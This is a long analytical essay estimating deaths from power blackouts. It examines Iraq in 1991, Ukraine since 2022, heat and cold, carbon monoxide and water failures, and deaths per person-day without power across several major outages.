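Zaidi reports that deaths from diarrhoea among children under five rose from 2.1 to 11.9 per 1,000 person-years, meaning per 1,000 children followed for a year. Iraq had about 3.3 million children of that age, so over the first eight months of 1991 the increase comes to

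9.8 per 1,000 × 3.3 million × 8/12 years ≈ 21,600 extra deaths.

That is a little under half of the estimated excess from all causes. The real share may be higher, because the researchers had a cause of death for only 76% of the children who died.

### Interviews in 271 neighbourhoods

These death rates come from a household survey, because Iraq's registration of deaths was too incomplete to use. For *Effect of the Gulf War on infant and child mortality in Iraq* (Ascherio and colleagues, 1992), interviewers visited 271 clusters of 25 to 30 households, chosen to represent the whole country. They asked every woman aged 15 to 49 for the dates of birth and death of all her children born since the start of 1985. The answers covered 16,076 children, 768 of whom had died.

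After adjustment for age, the risk of death was 3.2 times as high after the war began as before it (95% interval 2.8 to 3.7). Michael Spagat, who later co-wrote one of the studies of deaths after Hurricane Maria, gives the rates behind this in *Truth and death in Iraq under sanctions* (2010). Deaths of children under five rose from 43.2 per 1,000 live births in the five years before the war to 128.5 in the first eight months of 1991. With about 550,000 births in those eight months, the excess was

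(128.5 − 43.2) per 1,000 × 550,000 births ≈ 46,900 deaths.

The increase varied greatly with age and region.

| Group | Death rate compared with before the war |
|---|---|
| Under 1 month | 1.8 times (1.4–2.4) |
| 1 to 11 months | 4.1 times (3.3–5.2) |
| 1 to 4 years | 3.8 times (2.6–5.4) |
| Baghdad | 1.7 times |
| Central Iraq | 1.9 times |
| Southern Iraq | 3.4 times |
| Northern Iraq | 5.3 times |

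The three age figures are ratios, although Zaidi prints them as deaths per 1,000 births, which would make them implausibly low. The pattern by age fits contaminated water, because many newborns drink only breast milk. It would also fit hunger, which affects children more once they depend on other food.

The regional figures are less certain than the national one because they rest on fewer deaths. In the International Study Team's preliminary analysis of the same survey, the death rates and numbers of births imply about 214 child deaths in the whole sample between January and August 1991. Only about 28 were in Baghdad, compared with eight in the same months of 1990. That analysis estimated a 3.3-fold increase in Baghdad, nearly double the ratio in the published paper, which used all the years since 1985 as its baseline.

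The survey team's national baseline of 32.5 infant deaths per 1,000 births before the war was probably too low. *A Case Study in Estimating Casualties from War and Its Aftermath* (Daponte, 1993) notes that two other national surveys, in 1989 and 1990, had found rates in the low 40s. One likely reason for the gap is that the team dropped 96 children with incomplete records, 35 of whom had died, which removed 0.6% of the births but 4.4% of the deaths. With a baseline of 42, the rise to the post-war rate of 93 would be about 51 per 1,000 instead of 60, which lowers the excess among infants by about a sixth. The same omissions would have lowered the post-war rate too, so the real correction may be smaller.

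### An estimate for all ages

Daponte also estimated how many people of all ages died from the war's effects on health rather than violence. She projected the 1987 census forward and calculated that 110,000 of Iraq's 18.4 million people would have died in 1991 without a war. She then used model life tables to find the death rates at older ages that usually accompany the survey's post-war infant mortality rate. Demographers use these tables when a country has good data only for children. At those rates, deaths would have doubled, with an excess of about 111,000, including about 70,000 children under 15.

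She estimated that the war directly killed 3,500 civilians and 56,000 soldiers, and that violence after the war killed another 35,000 people. Far more civilians therefore died from indirect causes than from bombs.

Daponte's estimate of 70,000 child deaths in a year matches the survey's 46,900 in eight months because she took her post-war death rate from the survey. If the survey was wrong, her estimate would be too. The other 41,000 deaths, among people aged 15 and over, have even weaker support, because the survey collected no data on adult deaths. Daponte acknowledged that the usual relation between infant and adult mortality might not hold after a war. She also applied the survey's death rate to the whole of 1991, assuming that worse conditions early in the year and better ones later would balance out.

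The US Census Bureau estimated a lower toll of 70,000 deaths at all ages. It assumed that infant mortality had risen from 67 to 81 per 1,000, an increase only a quarter as large as Daponte's, but its death toll was nearly two thirds as large. The result must therefore depend heavily on other assumptions, such as those about adults.

Harvard researchers had projected many more deaths in May 1991, before anyone had surveyed a representative sample of households. They expected the delayed effects of the war to kill at least 170,000 children under five in the coming year, according to Human Rights Watch. Even if the survey's death rate for 1991 had lasted a full year, about 106,000 children would have died, including those who would have died without the war.

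### Separating the loss of power from everything else

The International Study Team considered it "nearly impossible" to separate the effects of the sanctions, the war and the uprisings on children's deaths. Iraq imported about 70% of its food when the United Nations imposed sanctions in August 1990. A year later, food prices had risen by 1,500 to 2,000%. Uprisings began in the north and south in March 1991, and huge numbers of people fled towards Turkey and Iran after the government crushed them.

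The uprisings are the easiest of these to allow for, because Baghdad did not have one. If child mortality had risen everywhere by the 70% seen in Baghdad, instead of more than tripling, the excess would have been about

46,900 × 0.7 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 15,000 deaths.

This is a rough guide to the effect the war and sanctions would have had without the uprisings. It may understate the effect of losing power, because Baghdad's water supply improved sooner than southern Iraq's. It also depends on the very few deaths recorded in the city.

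The effects of sanctions and power cuts are much harder to separate. The International Study Team's engineers inspected 18 water treatment plants and blamed their poor condition mainly on shortages of spare parts and chlorine, not on war damage. They considered the lack of electricity a substantial but secondary problem for drinking water, though it had stopped sewage treatment in Baghdad and the south.

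By the time of those inspections, about two thirds of the peak electricity supply had been restored. The lack of electricity must have mattered far more in February and March, when there was almost none. The causes also overlapped. Sanctions kept out parts for the power stations, so engineers made all their repairs with salvaged equipment. The bombing of chemical factories contributed to the shortage of chlorine.

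The loss of power was probably a major cause of the epidemic, but the same loss would be less likely to cause one in a country that can import chlorine, fuel and clean water. After Hurricane Maria, households in Puerto Rico went without piped water for about ten weeks on average, but deaths there did not come close to doubling.

### Manipulated surveys and the 1991 data

Two later surveys produced much larger death tolls from the sanctions. In 1995, researchers surveyed families in Baghdad with interviewers supplied by the Iraqi government, and Zaidi and a colleague estimated from the results that 567,000 children had died. Zaidi then went back with international supervisors and Jordanian interviewers. According to Spagat, they confirmed only nine of the deaths families had reported and could not fully confirm another 65. Zaidi published the discrepancy and partly withdrew the estimate.

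The second was a national survey that the UN children's agency, Unicef, ran in 1999. In central and southern Iraq, the government again provided the interviewers. The survey showed deaths of children under five rising from 59 per 1,000 births in 1990 to 116 in 1991, and then staying high. Dyson and Cetorelli (2017), in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, compared these results with three national surveys done after the fall of Saddam Hussein's government. None of the three shows a large or lasting rise after 1990, and all put the rate in the late 1990s at around 40 per 1,000. Dyson and Cetorelli concluded that the government had rigged the 1999 survey to build pressure for an end to sanctions.

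The 1991 survey was not open to manipulation in the same way. Its organisers chose the households without involving Iraqi officials. Most of the interviewers were students from Jordan, and none were Iraqi officials. Some families may still have exaggerated their losses.

The later surveys do count against it for another reason. They also cover 1991, and all three show only a slight rise in child mortality that year. Dyson and Cetorelli therefore think that the 1991 survey probably understated deaths before the war and overstated them afterwards. Dyson had thought otherwise in *On the Death Toll in Iraq since 1990* (2006), where he judged the 1991 data to be of fair quality and a sharp rise that year almost certain. He was arguing against a UN working group that had studied Iraq's 1997 census and found a rise of only about 10% in the early 1990s.

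The later surveys also have weaknesses. Women were asked about deaths 13 to 20 years earlier, and older women tend to leave some out. The surveys also missed families who had fled Iraq. Mothers may have given the wrong year for some deaths, which would flatten a short peak in mortality, but probably not enough to hide one this large. If the 1991 survey was right and mortality returned to normal that September, the rate for the whole year would have been about 57 per 1,000 above normal. Even if mothers' errors spread those extra deaths evenly over three years, the rate in each year would still be about 19 per 1,000, or more than 40%, above the pre-war rate.

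The figure of 46,900 is therefore probably too high, perhaps several times too high. A 10% rise would mean only about 2,400 extra child deaths in those eight months, which is hard to reconcile with reports of epidemics from hospitals all over the country. A toll of between 5,000 and 25,000 children seems more plausible than either, though this is a judgement that no survey directly supports. Daponte's estimate of 111,000 would also have to be lower.

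### Ukraine since 2022

Hackers briefly cut the power in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, but missiles and drones have since caused far longer outages. Russia began large-scale strikes on the energy system in October 2022 and has started a new campaign every autumn since, according to *The War on the Grid* (Global Rift, 2026), a history published on a blog. It cites UN human rights monitors, who reported that strikes had destroyed about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity by the summer of 2024, roughly half of what Ukraine needs in winter. Some cities had no power for 12 hours or more a day even in summer.

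Russia attacked Ukraine's power grid intensely again in late 2026. Ukraine's energy ministry counted more than 1,000 strikes on the energy sector between September and late November (ABC News, *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter*, 2026). On 8 November, 600,000 people had no electricity in the Dnipropetrovsk region alone (RFE/RL, *Russian Strikes On Energy Targets Leave 600,000 Ukrainians Without Electricity*). Within a week, almost 700,000 families across the country were without power (Mukhina, *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv*, 2026). Some areas had all-day blackouts (Zoria, *Ukraine’s grid operator kept all-day blackouts in parts of the country*, 2026).

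These numbers leave out most of the people affected, because scheduled cuts were also in force in most regions. For every 10 million people who lose power for 12 hours a day, a month of such cuts adds up to

10 million × 0.5 days × 30 = 150 million person-days,

more than half of Puerto Rico's total by the end of 2017. But half a day without power, repeated 30 times, is probably less dangerous than 15 days without a break. People can charge batteries, cook and heat their homes in between, and water companies can refill their tanks.

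Ukraine has been able to save electricity for essential facilities through scheduled cuts because it has never been without most of its supply for long, whereas Iraq had almost none for weeks. Strikes on 23 November 2022 blacked out the vast majority of Ukrainian consumers, according to the energy ministry, but power began to return within about a day. Crews keep making repairs, although Mukhina reports in *Russia is trying to break Ukraine’s power grid before winter* (2026) that those around Kyiv took about four days in November and that new strikes often damaged equipment before the work was finished.

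Ukraine can also import electricity, because its grid has been connected to the rest of Europe's since March 2022, and it can buy generators, fuel and parts from abroad. Iraq was under an embargo. In October 2026, the head of Ukraine's grid operator advised businesses and households to get their own sources of power, Global Rift reports.

But small batteries and generators cannot replace everything. The daughter of an elderly woman in Kyiv told ABC News that her mother had electricity for only a few hours a day and used power banks for the rest. The power banks could not heat her flat, and the building's heating, gas and water all stopped when the power did.

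### Measuring excess deaths during a war

UN monitors counted at least 18 civilians killed near the strikes on energy facilities between March and August 2024. That count covers only direct deaths. An estimate of excess deaths would also include indirect deaths, but a trustworthy one is very hard to make for Ukraine.

The first obstacle is uncertainty about the size of the population. Millions of people have left Ukraine and others have moved within it, so nobody knows exactly how many deaths to expect in each region. In Puerto Rico, one team's estimate of deaths more than doubled when it allowed for the people who had left, and far more people have left Ukraine. An error of a few per cent in the population could easily hide an outage effect as large as the one in Spain, about 5%.

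Apart from the power cuts, the war also kills civilians directly, closes hospitals near the front and interrupts treatment for people who flee. Many of these effects are worst in the regions with the longest power cuts, so a simple comparison between regions would attribute too many deaths to the outages. COVID-19 makes the years just before the invasion a poor baseline, and authorities cannot collect complete death records from occupied areas.

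Comparing neighbourhoods within one city would avoid much of this, because they share the same weather and much the same danger from missiles. People who have left would also affect the results less if the comparison covered only a few weeks. If the records of scheduled and emergency cuts are detailed enough, researchers could match them to deaths by address and test whether more people died in the weeks when their part of the city had less power than other parts. Dominianni and colleagues did something similar with New York's local outages. Like the comparison of Texas nursing homes, this would still miss any harm that affected everyone.

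## How a loss of power kills

A blackout can kill within minutes, for instance by stopping a ventilator. It can also take weeks to kill large numbers of people, as contaminated water did after the bombing of Iraq's power stations. The table lists the main causes of death in roughly the order they begin. The timings are approximate, and the causes overlap in a long blackout.

| What goes wrong | People most at risk | When deaths can begin | Main protection |
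|---|---|---|---|
| Home medical devices and lifts stop | People on ventilators or oxygen, people who cannot manage stairs | Minutes to hours | Spare batteries, oxygen cylinders |
| Emergency services become unreachable | Anyone with a heart attack, stroke or serious injury | Minutes to hours | Backup power for phone networks and call centres |
| People improvise power, heat and light | Whole households, at any age | First night | Carbon monoxide alarms, generators kept outdoors |
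| Homes become too hot or cold | Old and ill people, nursing home residents | One to three days | Generators for nursing homes, cooling and warming centres |
| Dialysis, medicines and home care stop | People with chronic illness | Days to months | Priority power for clinics, reserve medicines |
| Hospital generators fail | Patients in surgery or intensive care | Minutes after the failure | Regular tests, priority for fuel |
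| Water and sewage pumps stop | Infants, people in hot places | Days to weeks | Generators for pumps, bottled water, chlorine |

Hurricane Irma left 6.7 million customers in Florida without power in September 2017. *Deaths Related to Hurricane Irma* (Issa, Ramadugu et al., 2018) gives one of the most detailed breakdowns by cause, covering 129 deaths in three states. The storm's physical force killed 11 people. Loss of power contributed to 47 deaths, including 17 from heat, 16 from carbon monoxide and three among people whose medical treatment needed electricity.

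This count is a better guide to the causes of death than to the number of deaths. *Association Between Exposure to Hurricane Irma and Mortality and Hospitalization* found 262 more deaths among Florida's nursing home residents in the 30 days after the storm than in the same period of 2015. That is more than twice the 123 deaths that Issa and colleagues counted in the whole state. The two years may have differed in other ways, but official counts often miss indirect deaths like these.

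People also had warning of Irma, and 7 million evacuated. A cyberattack would probably come without warning, so the people most at risk would still be at home when the power failed.

### Medical devices, lifts and emergency calls

Many batteries for home medical equipment last about eight hours, according to *The association between power outages and cardiovascular and respiratory hospitalizations*, the study of 23 million Americans on Medicare. In Chiba, east of Tokyo, officials attributed at least seven of nine registered disaster deaths to the power cut that followed a typhoon in September 2019. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* reports that one person died because a home oxygen machine had no power.

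The Medicare study compared days that had an outage of eight hours or more to the same weekdays in the same month and county, adjusting for temperature, rain and wind. Emergency admissions for breathing problems rose most on the day of the outage. Admissions for heart and circulatory disease rose most on the following day, by 2.0% (95% interval 1.3–2.6%). The study found no duration below which the effect disappeared, and each extra hour without power added about 0.1% to both kinds of admission.

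Surprisingly, admissions for breathing problems rose less in counties where more people used powered medical equipment. Some of those people may have died before they could reach a hospital, or they may have been better prepared. The study counted admissions rather than deaths, so it cannot show whether either explanation is right. The comparison is also weak because the gap between counties could be small. Equipment users made up less than 0.5% of Medicare patients in the lowest quarter of counties and more than 0.8% in the highest, and the equipment included wheelchairs and beds.

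A blackout stops lifts as well as medical devices. Few people die from being trapped in a lift, but someone who cannot use the stairs may be unable to fetch water or medicine. Hurricane Irma's death toll includes 13 falls, some of which may have happened in the dark.

People can die of treatable emergencies when they can't reach help quickly. Mobile phone towers sometimes fail during long outages, which hampers the emergency response, according to *Surviving in the dark* (Budlender, 2024), a study of rolling blackouts in South Africa. Issa and colleagues attributed three deaths after Hurricane Irma to disrupted emergency medical services. The real number may be higher, as with other indirect deaths.

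### Carbon monoxide and fire

Generators and fuel-burning heaters produce carbon monoxide, which has no smell and can kill everyone in a house overnight. In July 2024, Hurricane Beryl cut power to 2.7 million customers in and around Houston. Within four days, hospitals had received many patients with carbon monoxide poisoning from home generators, as well as patients with heat illness (Fortune, 2024).

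Budlender cites research showing that rolling blackouts also increased house fires in South Africa, probably because people burned more fuel indoors and because the electricity surged when it came back. The official Texas count includes deaths from carbon monoxide and fire.

Carbon monoxide deaths from generators are among the easiest to prevent. Issa and colleagues recommend carbon monoxide detectors and public messages about generator safety. Officials need to give this advice before a blackout, because many people can't receive it once the power is out.

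### Heat and cold indoors

Losing air conditioning can kill frail people even when everything else works. *Power outages during heatwaves* (Nairn and Williams, 2019) describes a Florida nursing home whose cooling failed for five days. Of its 89 residents, 21 developed a sudden fever and five of those died. Most of the windows could not open. The only recorded indoor temperature was 31.7°C, which most healthy adults could tolerate.

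Issa and colleagues attributed 17 deaths after Hurricane Irma to heat. Fourteen of those people had lived in one nursing home that was without power for several days. The report originally described the building as an assisted-living facility, which an *Erratum* (2019) corrected.

Skarha and colleagues measured the effect across Florida. They compared 27,892 residents of nursing homes that lost power after Irma with 26,203 residents of homes that kept it. The odds of dying were 25% higher in the homes without power over the first seven days (95% interval 5–48%) and 12% higher over 30 days (2–23%). Deaths are uncommon enough over such short periods for odds and risks to be nearly the same. If the usual death rate was steady, the risk in the last 23 days was therefore about

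(30 × 1.12 − 7 × 1.25) ÷ 23 ≈ 1.08

times as high as in homes with power. This suggests that people continued to die from the effects of the outage after the first week, and that it had not merely brought deaths forward by a few weeks. The intervals are too wide to be sure.

The residents who lost power were slightly older and sicker than those who kept it, and Skarha and colleagues adjusted only for features of the homes. But the first-week increase was between 18% and 25% in every age group, so age is unlikely to explain it. The figures may understate the danger of a long blackout, because the study counted outages of any length. Only about 55% of the homes that reported a duration lost power for more than a day.

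In response to the nursing home deaths, Florida required nursing homes to have enough backup power and fuel to run air conditioning for 96 hours. Legislators estimated that this would cost the industry about $121 million over five years, and many homes struggled to comply.

The study of the 2019 typhoon near Tokyo covered people of all ages. It divided the region into 136 fire-service districts, 46 of which lost power, and compared how deaths changed in the two groups. After adjustment, the outage raised deaths by 11% (2–22%) in the first three days, and deaths then returned to normal. Ambulance journeys for heat illness doubled and stayed high for six days. The estimate for deaths depends heavily on the adjustment. Without it, the effect would be about 23%, because the raw death rate rose by 29% in the districts that lost power and by 5% in the others.

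Heat may not have caused those extra deaths. If it had, hot days should have been deadlier in districts that lost more of their electricity. The study found no such pattern, although its interval was too wide to rule out a moderate one. Other possible causes include failed medical equipment and the typhoon itself, which probably did more damage in the districts that lost power.

Cold was the main cause of death in the official Texas count. The Medicare study found no larger effect of outages on cold days than on other days, but heart admissions rose more on hot days. Most of the outages it covered were ordinary, and few would have left houses built for a warm climate without power through several days of hard frost, as happened in Texas.

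### Interrupted treatment and home care

People who depend on regular treatment may survive the first days of a blackout and die later. Most dialysis patients need treatment about three times a week, so they are in danger within days if their clinic closes. People with diabetes can come into danger more gradually if they run out of insulin or cannot keep it cold.

*Excess Mortality Attributed to Hurricane Irma Among Assisted Living Residents* (Hua, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) compared death rates in Florida in 2017 with those in 2015. Among residents with diabetes, the share who died within 30 days rose from 0.6% to 0.9%. The share who died within 90 days rose by 43%, from 2.1% to about 3.0%, so most of the extra deaths came after the first month. In nursing homes, the excess over 2015 grew from 262 deaths at 30 days to 433 at 90 days. Neither comparison separates the effects of losing power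 from the hurricane's other effects. Cowan and colleagues also attribute worsening chronic disease in Puerto Rico to disrupted health care and displacement.

In a widespread blackout, patients can't travel to a working clinic, so reserve medicines and backup power at clinics matter more than in a local one. Clinics can treat patients early before a forecast hurricane, but not before a surprise attack.

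### Hospitals without power

Most large hospitals in rich countries have generators, so the greatest danger is that a generator breaks down or runs out of fuel. Even a small outage in Berlin in 2019, when a severed cable cut power to 70,000 people, affected a unit with 23 patients in intensive or intermediate care, according to *Patients' views of the healthcare services during power outages*.

Hospitals in poorer countries often have much less protection from power cuts. Reuland (2019) reports on 44 health facilities in Malawi, most of them connected to the grid. They had weekly power interruptions averaging 10 hours, and fewer than a third had a working backup source. Facilities with inadequate power also tended to have an irregular water supply and poorly sterilised equipment.

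*The effect of power outages on in-facility mortality in healthcare facilities* (Apenteng et al., 2018) estimates, from a nationally representative 2012 survey in Ghana, that a patient's risk of dying in a facility rose by 43% for each day the power was out for more than two hours. The risk was lower in rural facilities than in urban ones with equally frequent outages.

This association may not be causal. Facilities with frequent outages may also have fewer staff, older equipment or sicker patients, and Budlender notes that the Ghana study explicitly says its result should not be read as causal. The figure also can't apply to a long blackout, because a risk that rose by 43% each day would be about 12 times as high after a week, which is implausible.

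Budlender's own study has a stronger design but a very uncertain result. It compares deaths in Cape Town, which can shield some areas from South Africa's rolling blackouts, with deaths in a weighted mix of other places that had no such protection. Each hour of blackout avoided appeared to prevent 16 deaths (3 to 29) among people aged 65 and over. The central figure seems too high, because New York, with roughly twice the population, had only about three excess deaths per hour in its 2003 blackout. Budlender warns against applying the estimate to other places or periods.

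### Water and sewage

Water systems usually store some water, so taps may run for hours or days after the pumps stop. Budlender notes that supply can stay off after the power returns because the system takes time to recover. He cites reports that water shortages caused by blackouts contributed to the heatstroke deaths of five South African farm workers.

Downer and colleagues suggest that staff in Texas nursing homes without water would have struggled with the washing and mouth care that help prevent infections. This may be one reason why deaths rose most clearly in homes that lost both power and water.

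The Texas storm left 14 million people under notices to boil their water, yet the state's list of causes of death includes no waterborne disease. Most people can apparently survive a few days without safe tap water if they have fuel to boil it or can get bottled water. The danger grows when fuel and bottled water run out and sewage reaches the water supply, as it did in Iraq.

### Models of blackouts during heatwaves

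Major weather-related outages in the hot months of May to September rose from 245 in 2000–2009 to 399 in 2014–2023 in the United States, according to Climate Central's *Heat Season Power Outages* (2024). But nobody has measured the deaths from a total blackout lasting several days in extreme heat, so the estimates, some of them very high, come from models.

Nairn and Williams estimated how many more people would have died if Australian cities had lost power on the third day of past heatwaves, when deaths usually peak. They multiplied that day's excess deaths by the share of homes with air conditioning and by how much air conditioning reduces risk, which they put at 40% to 80%.

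This method gives too low a result. The recorded deaths occurred while most people had air conditioning, so they already reflect its protection. If *E* is the recorded excess, *a* the share with air conditioning and *r* the reduction in risk, then *E* ÷ (1 − *ar*) people would have died without it. The extra deaths are therefore

*E* × *ar* ÷ (1 − *ar*).

| Heatwave | Excess deaths on day three | Extra deaths in a blackout, as published | Extra deaths with the corrected formula |
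|---|---|---|---|
| Adelaide, 2009 | 28 | 10–21 | 16–78 |
| Melbourne, 2014 | 75 | 24–47 | 35–129 |
| Brisbane, 2004 | 21 | 7–13 | 9–34 |

The correction matters most where nearly everyone has air conditioning, as in Adelaide. The corrected figures still depend on how well air conditioning protects people from heat, and the evidence on that conflicts. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, households around Tokyo cut their electricity use by up to 18%. Nairn and Williams cite a study that found no resulting rise in heat deaths there, whereas the Tokyo typhoon study cites an estimate that energy saving caused more than 7,000 early deaths a year across Japan.

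*How many people did the Beryl blackout kill?* (Dessler, 2024) estimated heat deaths from the blackout in Houston by assuming that, without air conditioning, people there would be as vulnerable to heat as people in Chicago or Seattle. It used existing curves of how deaths rise with temperature in those two cities, and assumed that all of Houston had no power for two days and half of it had none for three more. The estimate was 63 deaths using Chicago's curve and 361 using Seattle's.

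PBS's *Hurricane Beryl death toll in Texas rises to 36* (2024) reports that officials had confirmed at least 36 deaths from all causes in Texas by 25 July. One was Pamela Jarrett, a 64-year-old who used a wheelchair and a feeding tube and died of heat on her fourth day without power, according to PBS's *Heat-related deaths climb in Texas after Hurricane Beryl left millions without power* (2024). Dessler's higher totals are plausible because official counts miss many heat deaths, but he describes them as accurate only to within an order of magnitude. His method is biased downward because people in Chicago and Seattle still have fans and working hospitals, and upward because people in Seattle are less used to heat than people in Houston.

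The highest estimate comes from *How Blackouts during Heat Waves Amplify Mortality and Morbidity Risk* (Stone, Gronlund and colleagues, 2023), which modelled a five-day heatwave in three US cities. In the model, a blackout raised heat deaths from 2 to 6 in Atlanta, from 107 to 221 in Detroit, and from 19 to about 13,250 in Phoenix, nearly 1% of the city's population. The paper describes the Phoenix increase as about 700%, but it is about 700-fold.

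In the model, every home loses power for 48 hours, and power returns in stages over the next 72 hours. Everyone stays at home rather than going to a cooling centre, and no one rescues or evacuates the most vulnerable. These assumptions raise the death toll, but they can't explain why Phoenix is so different from the other two cities.

Much of that difference comes from the way the model turns indoor heat into deaths. Published curves relate deaths to outdoor temperature, so Stone and colleagues converted the temperature each person experienced into an equivalent outdoor temperature:

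equivalent outdoor temperature = (experienced temperature − constant) ÷ slope.

The slope is how much a person's experienced temperature normally rises for each degree of increase outdoors. It is small where air conditioning keeps homes at a steady temperature. If it were 0.1, the average rise of 6.4°C that the model predicts for people in Phoenix would count as an extra 64°C outdoors.

There are no data on deaths at such temperatures. Phoenix would normally have roughly 150 deaths in five days, so 13,250 deaths would mean a risk nearly 90 times as high as usual. In the paper's source for Phoenix, the risk of death was only 1.21 times as high at 40.6°C as at 33.3°C. If the risk kept rising at the rate the paper lists, about 5.5% per degree, a 90-fold increase would require an equivalent temperature above 100°C for at least some residents. Stone and colleagues also had to cap each person's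 risk of death at 100%.

The death toll in the Phoenix model is very sensitive to small changes in temperature. Reflective roofs lower the average temperature people experience in the model by 1.3°C and cut deaths by 66%. An error of similar size in the simulated indoor temperatures could therefore change the death toll about threefold.

Stone and colleagues defend the scale of their estimate by comparing it with deaths among homeless people in the Phoenix area, about 1.6% of whom died from heat in 2021. But those deaths occurred over a whole summer among people without regular shelter, whereas Stone and colleagues predict more than half that death rate for the entire city in five days. They also point out that overwhelmed hospitals could raise the toll above their estimate. This is a fair concern, even if their figure of 816,570 emergency visits is as doubtful as their number of deaths.

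Dessler's method gives 1,200 to 2,800 deaths for a similar blackout in Phoenix. That range seems more credible than 13,250 because it relies on death rates from real cities, although it too extends those rates to hotter weather than the cities usually have.

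## Deaths per person-day without power: comparing the blackouts

The *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015), a US government working draft covering natural, accidental and deliberate threats, estimated deaths from an attack on the grid by scaling the deaths in one real blackout in proportion to person-days without power. This method is simpler than the heatwave models and can put other blackouts on a common scale, but the draft contains an error that makes its death rate about six times too low.

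The scenario is a physical attack that cuts power to at least one metropolitan area for three hours or more. The project team estimated the harm at three levels.

| | Low | Best estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of blackout | None, or a few hours at night | 3 hours in the daytime | 1 day |
| People without power | Not specified | 2,138,460 | 50 million |
| Deaths | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Direct economic loss | $15 million | $46 million | $5.7 billion |

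The team modelled the high case on the blackout of August 2003 and took the 90 deaths from Anderson and Bell. For the best estimate, it used the median population of the 50 largest US metropolitan areas and scaled the deaths down:

90 deaths × (2,138,460 people × 3/24 day) ÷ (50,000,000 people × 1 day) ≈ 0.48 deaths,

which it rounded to zero.

The 90 deaths all happened in New York City, which had about 8 million people, but the 50 million figure counts everyone who lost power across the northeastern United States and Canada. The calculation is therefore correct only if the blackout killed nobody outside the city. The team knew the deaths were all from the city and warned that New York's density probably made the figure high for other places. Lower density is a reason to expect a lower death rate elsewhere, but not to assume that nobody died.

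Dividing by the city's own population gives about 11 deaths per million person-days, compared with 1.8 in the draft. That rate would make the best estimate three deaths and the high estimate about 560. The team calculated economic losses more consistently. It multiplied a cost of $114.39 per person per day by the number of people without power, so those losses do cover everyone in the scenario.

The draft's rate of 1.8 deaths per million person-days is low compared with the Texas blackout. At that rate, the blackout would have killed about 58 people, but the official count was 246 and the estimate of excess deaths was 702.

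### The rates for four blackouts

No published study gives the rates in the last column below. Each rate is excess deaths divided by person-days without power in the same place.

| Blackout | People without power | Average duration | Person-days | Excess deaths (95% interval) | Deaths per million person-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | 55 million | 10 hours | 23 million | 173 (20–325) | 8 (1–14) |
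| New York City, 2003 | 8 million | 1 day | 8 million | 90 (45–135) | 11 (6–17) |
| Texas, 2021 | 18.4 million | 42 hours | 32 million | 702 (426–978) | 22 (13–30) |
| Puerto Rico, 2017, from death registrations | 3.2 million | 84 days | 270 million | 1,318 (1,069–1,568) | 5 (4–6) |
| Puerto Rico, 2017, from the household survey | 3.2 million | 84 days | 270 million | 4,645 (793–8,498) | 17 (3–31) |

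On a normal day, about 20 to 25 of every million people in these places die. A rate of 11 extra deaths per million person-days without power therefore means that the average risk of death rose by about half while the power was off. In Texas, it about doubled.

The intervals in the last column are too narrow because they account for uncertainty in the number of deaths but not in the number of person-days without power. In New York, for example, the rate was 15 if the average outage lasted 18 hours, but 9 if everyone was without power for the full 29 hours.

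For Texas, the duration comes from *The Winter Storm of 2021*, a University of Houston online survey of 1,500 adults. People who lost power were without it for 42 hours on average, but this varied widely. Half were without power for 36 hours or less in total, and half had no single outage longer than 19 hours. The other survey of Texan households implies 47 million person-days without power, which would lower the rate to 15 deaths per million person-days. Subtracting the roughly 200 deaths that cold alone might have caused would lower it to 11, the same as in New York.

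Other choices would raise the Texas rate. BuzzFeed News' later estimate of 755 deaths gives a rate of 24. Both of its estimates cover a single week, so they leave out anyone who died later. The Texas Tribune (2022) reports that the official count covers deaths up to 4 June and includes people who died of their injuries long after the storm and people whose bodies were found during repairs to damaged homes.

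Puerto Rico's rate depends mostly on which death toll one uses. The household survey's estimate is the least reliable, for the reasons given earlier, so its rate of 17 deaths per million person-days is probably much too high. George Washington University's estimate, which corrects for people leaving the island, is about 2,100 deaths by the end of December, or 8 per million person-days. The table leaves out the university's full total of 2,975 because it includes deaths through the end of February, while the person-days stop in December. If an average of a third of the population still had no power in January and February, the total through February would be about 330 million person-days, and 2,000 to 3,000 deaths would give a rate of 6 to 9.

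A reasonable working range for a blackout lasting between ten hours and a few months is 5 to 20 deaths per million person-days. That is a narrow range for outages that lasted from ten hours to 84 days and totaled from 8 million to 270 million person-days. But it comes from only four blackouts, all in fairly rich places, and the similarity of their death rates may be partly luck.

### Is the tenth day as dangerous as the first?

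To multiply a single rate by person-days is to assume that

deaths = rate × people × days,

with the same rate on every day. The results for the four blackouts don't follow that pattern closely. The rate rises from 8 for ten hours to 11 for a day and 22 for about two days, then falls to between 5 and 8 for nearly three months. This may be a real effect of duration. It could also be an effect of the weather, which was mild in Iberia, hot in New York and freezing in Texas.

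In Puerto Rico, the death rate per person-day without power fell as the blackout went on. About 440 of Rivera and Rolke's 1,318 excess deaths came in the last 11 days of September, when almost nobody had power. That is 12 deaths per million person-days (440 deaths in 36 million person-days), close to New York's rate. For the rest of the year, the rate was about 4 per million. George Washington University's figures show a smaller fall, from about 10 per million in September and October to 6 in November and December. The early deaths include people killed by the hurricane itself, but the official count of 64 suggests there were too few of them to explain the whole difference.

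Texas had a higher death rate than Puerto Rico even when the same model was applied to both. Using that model, BuzzFeed News estimated 961 excess deaths in Puerto Rico in the weeks ending 23 September to 28 October. If nearly everyone there was without power throughout, that is about 8 deaths per million person-days, roughly a third of the Texas rate.

The rate should fall in a long blackout as people buy generators, move in with relatives or leave, and as outside help arrives. Some of the frailest people also die early, so those who remain are on average more robust. Applying the rate from the first 11 days in Puerto Rico through the end of the year would have predicted about 3,300 deaths, two and a half times Rivera and Rolke's estimate.

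Mortality displacement would also lower the rate. In Konstantinoudis and Riou's estimates for Spain and Portugal, extending the count from three days to a week lowers excess deaths from about 173 to about 53, and the rate from 8 to 2. That drop may be due to chance, and New York showed no similar drop.

In other circumstances the death rate could rise with time, as batteries, fuel and medicine run out. Experts from the US Environmental Protection Agency consulted for the risk assessment expected a cyberattack on infrastructure to cause almost no environmental harm at first, but warned that backup systems at sewage plants and chemical facilities could fail if the outage lasted more than a few days.

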